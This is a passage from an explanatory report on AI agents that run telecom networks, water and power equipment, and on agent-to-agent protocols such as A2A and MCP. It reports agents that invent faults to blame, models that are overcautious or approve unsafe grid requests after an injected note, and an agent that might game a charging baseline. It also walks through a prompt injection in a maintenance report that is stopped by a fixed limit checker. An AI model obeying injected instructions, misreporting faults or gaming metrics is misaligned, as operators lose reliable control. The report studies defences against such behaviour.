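Ten minutes later, A's load is 82% and the video is back above its target. But dropped calls in B have risen to 2%, because a temporary grandstand blocks B's signal and the digital twin's map does not include it. The agent therefore restores the old threshold, which it had saved. This stops further dropped calls in B but cannot reconnect the people whose calls failed, and A becomes congested again. The rollback also works only if nothing else has changed. If an energy-saving agent has meanwhile switched off one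 of A's transmitters, the old threshold will not bring back the old conditions.

The remaining option is to raise the priority of emergency video in A, which slows everyone else's connection. The intent sets no minimum speed for ordinary users, so the agent should ask an engineer how much speed those users can lose. The engineer may also know about the grandstand.

### What operators report

TM Forum offers operators a tool to evaluate their own level, and since 2025 it has sold or supplied a second step in which auditors check the result, according to TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025). By June 2026 it had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators. The effects that operators and vendors claim for some prominent cases come almost entirely from the companies themselves:

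| Operator | Task | Level | Claimed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBN Co, Australia, with Ericsson | Coping with weather that bends radio signals | 4 | No figure given |
| TDC NET, Denmark, with Ericsson | Saving energy in the radio network | 4 | About 5% less energy per gigabyte |
| China Mobile | Running network operations centres | 4 | Over 30% less back-office maintenance labour, and 30% shorter repair times |
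| Telkomsel, Indonesia | Predicting network problems, in a regional trial | Not given | 12.6% less lost traffic, and 6% shorter repair times |
| Telefónica, Brazil and Germany | Two systems called Fractal and NetOptimizer | 4 | No figure given |

The Australian case shows what Level 4 means in practice. Telecoms Tech News reports that the system uses an AI agent to turn intents into tasks, predict poor service, find the cause, and apply a fix that it can roll back automatically. It does this without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". The validation covers one kind of work in NBN Co's fixed wireless network, which serves homes by radio instead of cable. People still set the objective and handle anything outside the standard flow.

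The Danish system has been in live use since May 2024, and Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* calls its certification the first at this level. The 5% figure covers only the part of the network where the system runs. Saving energy mainly requires good traffic forecasts, which a small prediction model can supply, so a Level 4 rating does not show that the system uses an LLM.

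China Mobile and Telkomsel reported their own figures, which Fierce Network takes from a TM Forum report. Without a comparable region that kept its old methods, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from new equipment or staff changes made at the same time. Telefónica announced its two cases in a statement that Pipeline published in 2025.

Humans also keep a role in the work that operators have automated most. The research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 operators and found that none had removed human reviewers from exception handling, according to Telecoms Tech News. TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault management is to process at least 90% of fault types automatically. The system should repair faults on its own when they need no site visit, though certain repairs still require manual review. For faults that do need a visit, it should diagnose the problem and recommend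 a solution to the technician.

Estimates conflict on how far the industry has progressed. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, and 21% of respondents to its latest survey put their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. With 125 respondents, two points is about three people. Accenture, a consulting firm, finds 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* reports that 6% run highly autonomous networks now and projects that 22% will reach Level 4 within three years.

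Differences in samples and definitions probably explain some of the gap, but the scale is also hard to apply. Fierce Network reports that TM Forum found its evaluation tool too subjective and is revising it. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* uses 45 sets of results from this tool and gives Asian operators the highest average, 3.56. The operators in the sample assessed themselves, and none was from North America.

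### Tests of fault diagnosis

Benchmarks test the agents more directly, though not on live networks. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains 234 tasks built from real maintenance cases with the help of 15 senior telecom engineers. The agent types diagnostic commands, and the benchmark replays recorded output from several vendors' real devices. In 126 tasks, the agent must name the faulty device, the faulty part and the cause. In the other 108, it must reconstruct the route that data takes through the network.

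The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, fully solved 48% of the fault tasks and 88% of the route tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 solved 35% and 32%. The agents often found part of the answer. The best one identified 75% of the causes on average but only 64% of the locations, and knowing the type of fault helps little if an engineer is sent to the wrong device.

The best agent also ran only about half of the diagnostic commands that the experts considered necessary. This figure may exaggerate the agent's weakness, because the benchmark accepts only the experts' commands as evidence. The researchers say they removed equivalent alternatives from the tasks to make this fair, but an agent could still reach the right answer in a way they did not foresee. Most of the researchers work for Huawei, which makes network equipment, though the agents they tested come from other companies.

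*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents respond when customers report faults that do not exist. Three agents were tested in 200 scenarios on eight small emulated networks with 4 to 32 devices. All three did very well when the report was accurate, and they coped when it blamed the wrong device. But when the network was healthy, they could keep looking until they found something harmless to blame. Claude Code did this in 11% of cases and an agent called SADE in 24%. If an operator received 300 reports of nonexistent faults a month, these rates would mean 33 false diagnoses by Claude Code and 72 by SADE.

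Vague reports caused more errors than confident but wrong ones, because they gave the agents little to check. The wording alone changed accuracy by up to 14.5 percentage points. An operator could reduce such errors with little effort by asking customers for the time, place and device before passing a report to an agent.

The two benchmarks give different impressions of how well agents find real faults. An agent can inspect everything in the small emulated networks, but in some CTBench tasks the decisive reading is hidden and the agent must infer it from others. Large operators' networks are more like CTBench in this respect. Neither benchmark lets an agent repair a live network, so they do not show how often a wrong diagnosis would lead to a harmful change.

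### At Level 4 "but not trusted"

"You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted," Guy Lupo, TM Forum's executive vice president for trustworthy AI and data, says in TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*. He means that an agent may resolve faults on its own while its operator cannot show what instructions the agent received, why it made a decision, or whether it stayed within its permissions. Logs may not be enough to establish this, he adds, and they were not enough in the procurement scenario. TM Forum has an interest in this distinction because it is launching a separate certification for trustworthy AI.

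The claim nevertheless follows from TM Forum's own definition of the levels. The table shows who does each task but not how well. A system that named the right cause in only 48% of cases, like the best agent in CTBench, could still sense, analyse, decide and act without help. In practice such a system would probably fail, because TM Forum also has operators track results such as repair times and the number of major faults. But good averages can hide rare, serious errors, so a 5% energy saving does not show that the system would keep a cell running during an emergency.

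A network's level of autonomy describes what it can do without people, which is different from what it is allowed to do. To set limits on what agents may do, Feng and colleagues propose that a third party certify the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to demonstrate that the agent stays within that level, and renew the certificate if the model, tools or environment changed. An operator that lets an agent adjust switching thresholds but not turn off cells needs a limit of this kind, whatever level its network has reached.

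Neither a TM Forum level nor such a certificate gives an error rate. To estimate one, an operator would have to count the changes its agent made, the ones it rolled back and the mistakes that engineers found later. Telecoms Tech News also suggests asking how often events fall outside the standard flow and who is on duty when they do. The figures claimed for the five deployments include none of these counts.

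## Power, water and factories: limits the agent cannot override

A bad setting in a mobile network may drop calls, which people can usually make again. In a waterworks it can burst a main, and in a chemical plant it can injure people. An operator who gives an agent any control over such equipment needs bounded actions, which have limits that something other than the agent enforces. For example, a switch can cut a pump's power when the pressure reaches 6 bar (about six times atmospheric pressure), whatever the agent decides. Telling the agent to stay below 6 bar is not enough, because it may misread or ignore the instruction.

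### Where AI fits in an industrial plant

Engineers often describe industrial sites with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment and computers into levels, from the machinery up to the business offices. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), used it in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) to show which kinds of AI have established or potential uses at each level.

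| Level | What it contains | Example in a waterworks | AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Pressure sensor, valve | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that sets a pump's speed | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Control screens for a pumping station | Predictive models that warn operators of early signs of a fault |
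| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Archive of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Purchasing, billing | LLMs and AI agents that improve business processes; analysis of exported plant data |

The agencies describe typical practice here and do not forbid LLMs below Level 4. Their guidance is also voluntary. They are blunter about safety, writing that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

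They also prefer to send data out of the plant for AI to analyse, without giving the AI standing access to the plant. An LLM in the offices could analyse a pump's history but not control the pump. Where AI does control equipment, they recommend limiting what it does without a human in the loop. If it performs badly, they recommend going back to conventional automation or to manual control, which works only if the staff have kept their skills.

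### The case against LLMs as safety functions

The agencies' stated reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can produce plausible but false information. Safety engineering offers a more exact version of the argument:

1. A safety function needs evidence that it rarely fails.
2. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.
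3. A new version of the model, or a change to the plant, puts those trials in doubt.
4. An operator will therefore rarely have valid evidence of this kind for an LLM, and should not use one as a safety function.

Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* divides the requirements for a safety function into what it must do and how likely it must be to do it. The international standard IEC 61508 expresses the required probability as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). If dangerous situations call for the function no more than once a year, the level depends on how often it fails when needed. SIL 2, for example, allows at most one dangerous failure per 100 demands, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. For functions used more often or continuously, the level depends on failures per hour, and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the limits.

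| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free trials needed | Failures per hour in continuous use | Failure-free running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 29 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 299 | Below 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Below 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

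The trial counts come from the same calculation as the earlier figures for a household agent. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, then

> *P*(no failure in *n* trials) = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a system fails once in 1,000 demands (*p* = 0.001), its chance of completing the test without a failure drops below 5% at 2,995 trials. A single failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

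### How well the argument holds up

Engineers can work out a SIL from how often equipment fails and how often it is tested, so they rarely count trials. Suppose a shut-off valve sticks once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it every year. Each fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the valve is out of action about 0.5% of the time. That is within the SIL 2 range, and the calculation doesn't require staging 299 emergencies. ABB, which makes control equipment, says demonstrating a SIL is "far more than a quantitative exercise". The standard also covers the design process, testing methods and backup equipment.

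This makes the argument stronger for SIL 2 and above. The valve calculation works because engineers know the valve's parts and how they fail. Nobody can assign failure rates to the billions of numbers inside an LLM, so the figures have to come mainly from trials. At SIL 1, many LLM agents could pass 29 trials, so the case against them depends on the standard's other requirements.

Three thousand trials are also cheap to run in a simulator. For *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, a study of power grid agents, Xia (2026) ran 1,500 simulated episodes for $61. But they covered only 150 physical situations, each repeated with different models and settings, and repeating a situation adds much less evidence than testing a new one. The trials also have to resemble the emergencies in which the function will be needed. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that AI could make erratic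 decisions in a natural disaster that its training data hardly covers. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs that make a system fail, even ones that random trials would rarely include.

An operator could avoid some of the problems with updates by running a fixed version of a model on its own computers. But the plant will still change, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate. Replacing the control software or rewording the maintenance log could also change an LLM's output, but neither would affect a mechanical relief valve, which opens at a set pressure.

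Human operators aren't certified this way either, as people often point out, and none handles 3,000 emergencies before a first shift. But plants don't rely on operators alone for safety. The pressure switch stops the pump even if the person on duty is asleep. The lack of such certification for humans is therefore a reason to let an LLM do some of an operator's work, but not to let it replace the safety functions. Even for an operator's work, the comparison is imperfect, because a model used in a hundred plants might make the same mistake in all of them at once, which human operators seldom do.

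### A pump with three layers of control

If the agent can't be the safety function, it can still propose actions for something simpler to check. Suppose a water company wants an agent to save electricity at a station that pumps water to houses and a hilltop reservoir. Every 15 minutes the agent proposes a pressure, and a conventional controller adjusts the pump's speed to maintain it. Between the two, a small fixed program applies these rules:

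> Refuse any proposed pressure that is below 3.5 bar, above 6 bar, or more than 0.3 bar from the current set point. If 30 minutes pass without an acceptable proposal, or the measured pressure stays outside 3.3 to 6.2 bar for 10 seconds, disconnect the agent and start the fallback controller.

The fallback controller gradually returns the pressure to the schedule the company used before it had an agent, 5 bar by day and 4.5 bar at night. The safety function is a separate pressure switch that has its own sensor and stops the pump at 8 bar. The agent has no connection to the switch.

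At one in the morning, the set point is 4.5 bar and few people are using water. The agent proposes 4.3 bar, the program accepts it, and the pump slows down. Fifteen minutes later, the agent reads a maintenance report in which an attacker has planted an instruction to flush the pipes at 9 bar. The agent proposes 9 bar and the program rejects it. The program checks only the number, so it does not have to recognise the prompt injection. It also does not reduce the proposal to 6 bar, because nobody asked for that change. The set point stays at 4.3 bar, and if the agent keeps proposing 9, the fallback controller takes over at half past one.

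Engineers can check this program exhaustively, as they can the safety module in a home. With pressures from 0 to 10 bar in steps of 0.1, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations of current and proposed set point, and a computer can try them all. The company still needs failure rates for the pressure switch, the sensors and the computer that runs the program.

This design does require a way for proposals to enter the plant's network, which the agencies would rather keep closed. The company can limit this access by accepting only a single number every 15 minutes.

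### What limit-checking misses

Suppose the agent switches between 4.3 and 4.6 bar every 15 minutes. Each change is within the rules, but 96 changes a day could wear out the pipes and valves. Or suppose it keeps the pressure at 3.5 bar all night to save electricity, and the reservoir runs dry at breakfast. The company can add rules for the sequences it foresees, such as a maximum number of changes per day or a minimum reservoir level at six in the morning.

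The limits themselves may be wrong. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested a checking layer for power grids that simulates each proposed action and refuses any that would overload a line or cut off part of the network. A random generator, standing in for a manipulated LLM, proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials. The layer released none of them, while a filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 through. Even with no failures in 500 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.76%. The test also favoured the layer, because Rafy used the layer's own network model to decide which actions were unsafe. When the lines' real capacity was 20% lower than the model assumed, the layer accepted 30% of the unsafe actions. Rafy tested only single actions, so the study provides no evidence about harmful sequences.

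False readings are another weakness. Xia found in simulations that a check tends to fail along with the agent when both use the same data, and that independent meter readings prevent most of the resulting errors.

Refusing an action can also do harm. If firefighters need more water, a 6 bar limit may block the right decision. If an agent proposes a remedy for an overloaded power line, refusing it leaves the line overloaded. Rafy's layer passes refused actions to a human operator or another controller, which helps if one of them can respond in time.

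### Google's cooling controller

Google used a design of this kind years before LLM agents. Its data centres need a lot of cooling, and the pumps, chillers and cooling towers affect one another in ways that are hard to express in rules. In 2016 its AI company DeepMind described neural networks that were trained on past readings from thousands of sensors and recommended settings to the staff. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break operating limits.

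DeepMind reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling, which reduced the building's total overhead (energy that does not go to the computers) by 15%. If a data centre uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, cutting the overhead by 15% lowers total energy use from 112 units to about 110. That saving is worthwhile at Google's scale, but it is much smaller than 40%.

The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which acted directly. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read the sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions, and chose the one that would use the least energy within its safety limits. The local control system checked the choice against its own limits before carrying it out.

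Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- The software discards actions when it is not confident of their effects.
- Both the cloud software and the local system check each action.
- The system monitors continuously for broken safety limits.
- It switches to a neutral state if the AI breaks one.
- It changes over smoothly, to avoid sudden jumps in the settings.
- The cloud and the data centre stay in constant contact.
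- Conventional rules are ready to take over.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

The local limits do the same job as the checking program at the pumping station, and the conventional rules do that of the fallback controller. The local limits matter most because they do not depend on the cloud software being right.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. Compared with the period before AI control, cooling efficiency improved by 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. The 30% and the earlier 40% come from different measurements, so the difference between them can't be used to estimate the savings Google gave up. All of these figures are Google's own, and MIT Technology Review's article on the change, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), also took its results from the company.

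DeepMind and Google later tested a similar approach in other buildings with Trane, which manages building systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward. It chose targets for the existing controllers and handed control back to them when it had no safe action available. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the two trials as real evidence but notes that they were experiments, not a lasting, widespread deployment.

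### Learned controllers in a gas plant

Industrial companies have since given similar systems control of heavier equipment. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several "autonomous control AI agents" were working at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They run the core of a unit that uses liquid amine to remove acid gases from natural gas.

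According to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, these agents also use reinforcement learning. Yokogawa trained them on a simulated plant, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the real plant's control system so that its existing safety functions still applied. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, but the companies are still evaluating the project and both have an interest in its success.

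An agent of this type reads sensor values and outputs settings. False sensor readings could mislead it, but an attacker cannot manipulate it by planting an instruction in a maintenance report, as they could with an LLM. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how an LLM would do the same job.

### LLM agents on power grids

Evidence about LLM agents on the grid comes mostly from simulators. In *GridMind* (2025), an LLM interprets an engineer's question and conventional software calculates the power flows. The system checks each result before the LLM explains it, for instance by confirming that the calculated supply and demand balance. *Grid-Agent* (2025) proposes repairs for overloads and voltage problems, tries them in an isolated simulation first, and can undo them automatically. The paper calls this design suitable for critical infrastructure, but its tests used standard model networks,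 which lack the outdated records and broken sensors of a real grid. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) rates Grid-Agent's safety checks as partial and another system's as implicit, and finds none in a third.

Power companies use AI more cautiously. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that they use it to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that uneven results and a lack of auditable records are holding back wider use. Two projects are still at the research stage. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI tools for grid operators in a laboratory control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced funding for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine", according to POWER's *AI Is Usually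 Cast as a Grid Burden*.

In one trial on real equipment, software adjusted electricity demand without touching the grid's own controls. National Grid and its partners used it to reduce the electricity use of 96 AI chips in a London data centre during more than 200 simulated grid events. T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026) reports cuts of up to 40% without interrupting key computing tasks, and in one scenario a cut of about 30% within 30 seconds. The article does not describe the software as an LLM agent.

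In Xia's simulations, three Claude models decided whether solar installations could send more power into a local network without pushing its voltage too high. The models weren't required to check independent meters, but did so in 89 to 100% of episodes. They were also overcautious, allowing only 68 to 76% of the extra power requested when the full amount was safe and the data was accurate.

A note saying that verification was unnecessary led the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading the wrong meters, and the largest model, Opus 5.5, approved none. The 330 runs with unsafe requests produced eight voltage violations, and a check outside the agents' control would have prevented seven of them.

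In a follow-up experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the same check as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in 100%. Making the check compulsory did not reduce their violations, because nearly all of them came from requests that the check had wrongly approved, mostly when the network's records were wrong. For these two models, a better check would have helped more than a stricter rule about using it. But a simple script that never used the check caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory. The compulsory check also blocked all of the script's safe requests, because the script never submitted them for approval.

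## The Internet of Agents: the idea and its protocols

The agents described so far each work for one household, company or network operator. Researchers and companies have proposed linking agents with different owners into an "Internet of Agents". For example, a household's agent could agree to charge the car later in return for payment from the local grid company. The proposals differ widely, and several of the protocols they need do not exist yet.

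### Different meanings of the phrase

In the 2010s, "Internet of Agents" meant giving IoT objects, such as lamps and sensors, their own software agents that could pursue goals and coordinate with other objects. *Agentification of the Internet of Things* (Pico-Valencia and Holgado-Terriza, 2018) reviews this approach. These agents predate LLMs, and one person could own all of them.

Chen and colleagues used the name for a research platform on which LLM agents from different developers form teams. Their paper, *Internet of Agents* (2024), gives the example of writing a research paper. An agent that specialises in AI research sends a server a list of keywords, including "Paper Writing", and the server returns four matching agents. The first agent starts a group chat with two of them, one with access to scholarly databases and one skilled in academic writing. Software then guides the chat from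 brainstorming to assigning tasks and editing the text together. Chen and colleagues reported that their platform outperformed the systems they compared it with, but they used models that are now more than two years old. The agents also find one another through a shared server, which is much easier than finding a stranger's agent on the Internet.

In *The Internet of Agents*, a paper from Cisco's Outshift group, Pandey (2025) uses the term for a new communication layer on top of today's cloud services, where any vendor's agent could announce itself and find others. The layer would carry open-ended requests, such as "find the best price", and answers that are only probably right. In one example, drug discovery, one agent proposes drugs, a robotic agent runs laboratory experiments, and others check safety and compliance. Pandey expects the new layer to drive "a refresh across our portfolio"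 at Cisco, which sells network equipment.

*Internet of Agents*, a survey by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), describes the broadest version of the idea, an infrastructure for billions of agents, including chatbots, robots and vehicles. It would consist of many smaller networks, each with a gateway that keeps a register of local agents and sends other gateways a description of what those agents can do. Agents would exchange machine data, such as model parameters, as well as text. This is a design for a future system, and the figure of billions is a forecast.

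Morabito and Tatipamula restrict the idea to the physical agents discussed earlier. They consider these agents a new basic unit of the Internet, as host computers were for the early Internet and sensors were for the IoT.

A useful working definition of the Internet of Agents is a proposed network in which agents with different makers and owners find, identify and commission one another. The agents can be software or machines. Ten agents that one company runs on its own servers do not qualify, because they have the same owner. A home agent that reads a weather forecast does not qualify either, because the forecasting service is not an agent.

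### Tools and other agents

Two protocols dominate current work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to one another.

A tool call requests a defined operation, such as reading a car's battery level. With MCP, the company that offers the tool runs a server, and the agent's software can list the server's tools and call them in a standard format. An A2A request gives another agent a task. That agent works out the steps itself, may ask for more information, and can take hours or days. A home agent might use MCP to control the car charger and A2A to deal with the grid company's agent. The two uses overlap, since a developer can also offer a whole agent as an MCP tool if callers need only a single answer from it.

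To offer its services through A2A, an agent publishes an agent card, which describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) compares the protocol's role with those of MCP and several other projects that the foundation hosts. In plain words, a grid company's card might read:

A listing for a charging offers agent would include its name, its provider (the grid company), its skill (making offers to households that can delay charging a car), its sign-in requirement (a customer account), and the address for requests.

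When one agent sends another a task, A2A gives both a common set of labels for its progress, such as submitted, working, waiting for input, completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. The agents share messages and results, but each keeps its memory and tools private. The labels don't measure quality, so "completed" means only that the receiving agent considers the task finished.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is a rival to A2A. According to Caballar and Stryker's *AIエージェント・プロトコルとは*, an IBM introduction in Japanese, a client agent in A2A sends a task to a remote agent, much as a browser sends a request to a website, while in ANP the two agents are equals.

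| | A2A | ANP |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Client and server | Peer to peer |
| Identity | Web sign-in methods and signed agent cards | Decentralised identifiers, which an agent's owner can create without a central registry |
| Message format | Set by the protocol | Agents can negotiate how to communicate |

ANP's flexibility could help agents whose makers never planned for them to interact. But if two agents agree on a format by themselves, nobody can test it beforehand. A decentralised identifier proves only that an agent holds a certain secret key. The household would still need a way to check that the key belongs to its grid company.

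### Permission, payment and reputation

Delegation can mean giving another agent a task or giving it permission to use something. A2A handles tasks. Most web services handle permission with OAuth, a protocol that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password.

OAuth works well when one program needs access to one service. It is harder to use when an agent passes work to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third. Least privilege has to hold for each agent, and the last service in the chain has to be able to identify whom the work is for. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, discussed this at a meeting in July 2026. Stephen Farrell, a participant, was concerned that nobody had yet shown agents could pass such information along safely. Pamela Dingle pointed out that ending a session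 is much harder than starting one, especially if an agent is no longer available (IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026)).

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent present cryptographic evidence that its user agreed to a purchase. This protects a shop from a customer who denies approving the order, but it does not show that the agent made a good choice. More than 60 organisations support AP2, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

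Reputation, a record of past behaviour that helps strangers decide whom to trust, has no common standard. Pandey wanted it in the new layer from the beginning. When Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, it listed reputation, agent identity and delegated authority as topics for other standards to cover. A reputation system has to stop an agent with a bad record from starting again under a new name.

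### One exchange: delaying a car's charge

Suppose a resident plugs in her car at six in the evening. It needs 21 kilowatt-hours by seven the next morning, which takes three hours at 7 kilowatts. Demand on the grid is highest between six and nine, so the grid company pays households 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour they move to a later time. The resident has given her agent this permission:

> Until 31 December, the agent may accept offers from our grid company to delay charging the car, as long as the car is ready by seven in the morning. It may send the company the charger's meter readings. It may not share the calendar or let anyone else control the charger.

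The agent gets the company's name from the electricity bill and fetches the company's agent card from its website. It checks the site's security certificate and the signature on the card. It then asks for an offer, stating that the car needs 21 kilowatt-hours by seven. The company's agent offers $2.10 if the car does not charge before nine.

The home agent checks that the resident's permission covers the offer, accepts it and sets the charger to start at eleven. The car has the electricity it needs by two in the morning. The home agent sends the meter readings, and the company credits $2.10 to the next bill.

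| Step | What is standardised | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Find the company's agent | Fetching an A2A agent card from a known website | Finding suitable agents of companies the household has never heard of |
| Verify it | Web certificates, signed agent cards | Judging whether the company keeps its promises |
| Accept the offer | A2A messages; separate standards for energy requests | A common way to prove that the resident allowed her agent to accept |
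| Report completion | A2A messages and task labels | What counts as proof that the household delayed charging |
| Get paid | Ordinary bill credits; AP2 for purchases | A common way for a company's agent to pay a household's agent for a service |

A2A has a stable published specification but has not gone through a formal standards body like the IETF, so it is standardised only in a loose sense. The certificates that secure websites have a much longer track record.

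A2A also fits this exchange awkwardly. Its task labels track the work of the agent that receives a request, but here the household sends the request and then does the work. The company's agent could instead send the household a task, but the home agent would then need its own public address, which few homes have.

The hardest part, which no communication protocol solves, is establishing whether the car would otherwise have charged between six and nine. The meter can show only that the car used no electricity then. If the resident always charges at eleven, the company has paid $2.10 for nothing. It could estimate her normal behaviour from previous evenings, but an agent told to "keep the bill low" might start charging at six for a week to raise the estimate.

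An ordinary program could also handle the whole exchange. OpenADR, an established standard for automated demand response, already lets power companies send such requests to programmed equipment. An agent becomes useful when the household's plans change, for instance if the resident mentions a 5 a.m. flight.

### Moltbook: an open network in practice

The household in the example already knows its grid company. Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had far looser entry conditions. Agents posted and replied to one another, while people were only supposed to watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the program from the gym incident.

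The agents interacted less than one would expect from the number of posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed the forum's first three and a half days and found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and about a third of messages were exact copies of others. These findings are weak evidence about agents that trade or share tasks, because the period was short and the agents on the forum had no joint work to do.

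People were also more involved in the forum than its premise implied. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz (2026) found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk or post while posing as an agent. A reputation system that counted each agent's vote equally would have been easy to manipulate there.

Wiz found these numbers because the forum's database was open to outsiders. It exposed 1.5 million access keys, about 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. An attacker could have used the keys to take over agents' accounts and post as them. Any agent that read those posts would have been vulnerable to prompt injection from a seemingly trustworthy source. The open database was an ordinary web security mistake that a better agent protocol would not have prevented. Moltbook fixed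 it after Wiz reported it.

### The state of the standards in late October 2026

Several organisations are working on the missing pieces, with very different amounts of progress.

| Organisation | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | A2A and MCP | Published specifications, in use |
| IETF | Finding agents by name | Working group approved on 22 October; no protocol yet |
| IETF | Sessions between agents | Proposed group; members disputed its scope in July |
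| IETF | Identifying bots to websites made for people | Working group since October 2025; does not cover agent-to-agent links |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Shared meanings for agents' messages | Community group with a draft charter |
| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Started in February 2026 |

The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects on behalf of many companies, has managed A2A since June 2025. In August 2026 it moved the protocol to its Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Google therefore no longer controls A2A alone, but it remains an important contributor.

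The IETF's work on agent discovery began with much larger ambitions than it has now. At a July session, according to notes published by the IETF (2026), engineers asked whether an agent could realistically search the whole Internet for a French-to-English translator. Eric Rescorla called discovery on that scale "not plausible", and Jonathan Rosenberg considered it unsolvable. Others objected that a system for finding agents makes little sense without a way to tell which ones are malicious.

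The charter that followed, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers only discovery on a local network, within a single organisation, and between parties that already trust one another. It leaves out open-ended search, ranking, identity management and methods for evaluating trust. The household's agent knows the company's name, so it could benefit from the group's work. An agent looking for the best offer from any company would need something else, such as a commercial directory.

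Many proposals are only individual drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF. *Zero-Configuration Agent Discovery* (Jakab and Brockners, 2026) suggests finding agents on a local network with the methods that computers already use to find printers. This could help a home agent find a new charger. *Problem Statement for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Akhavain, Moussa and King, 2026) describes how discovery now depends on private directories and manual setup. Neither draft is a standard, and the new working group may adopt other ideas.

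In a show of hands in July, participants supported forming agentproto, a proposed group on sessions between agents, by 154 to 51, but rejected its initial scope by 124 to 38. While 137 were willing to write or review documents, only 42 were willing to implement the protocols. The votes were not binding, and the figures come from draft minutes that a co-chair compiled from human notes with an AI agent. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page listed 12 related drafts that month, none of them adopted. The October charter on discovery lists agentproto among the groups to coordinate with, so the proposal had not been abandoned.

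At the W3C, which develops web standards, the Semantic Agent Communication Community Group wants to define shared ways of describing identity, delegation and intent. Community groups can publish reports, but those are not W3C standards. NIST's initiative is broader than protocol writing and is meant to encourage industry standards and research on agent security and identity.

### Announced support and actual use

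The Linux Foundation announced in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, up from more than 50 a year earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation gave the same figure in August. A company can support a protocol without its customers ever using it, and membership of the foundation is even weaker evidence of use. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) lists companies and government bodies that may have joined mainly to influence the standards.

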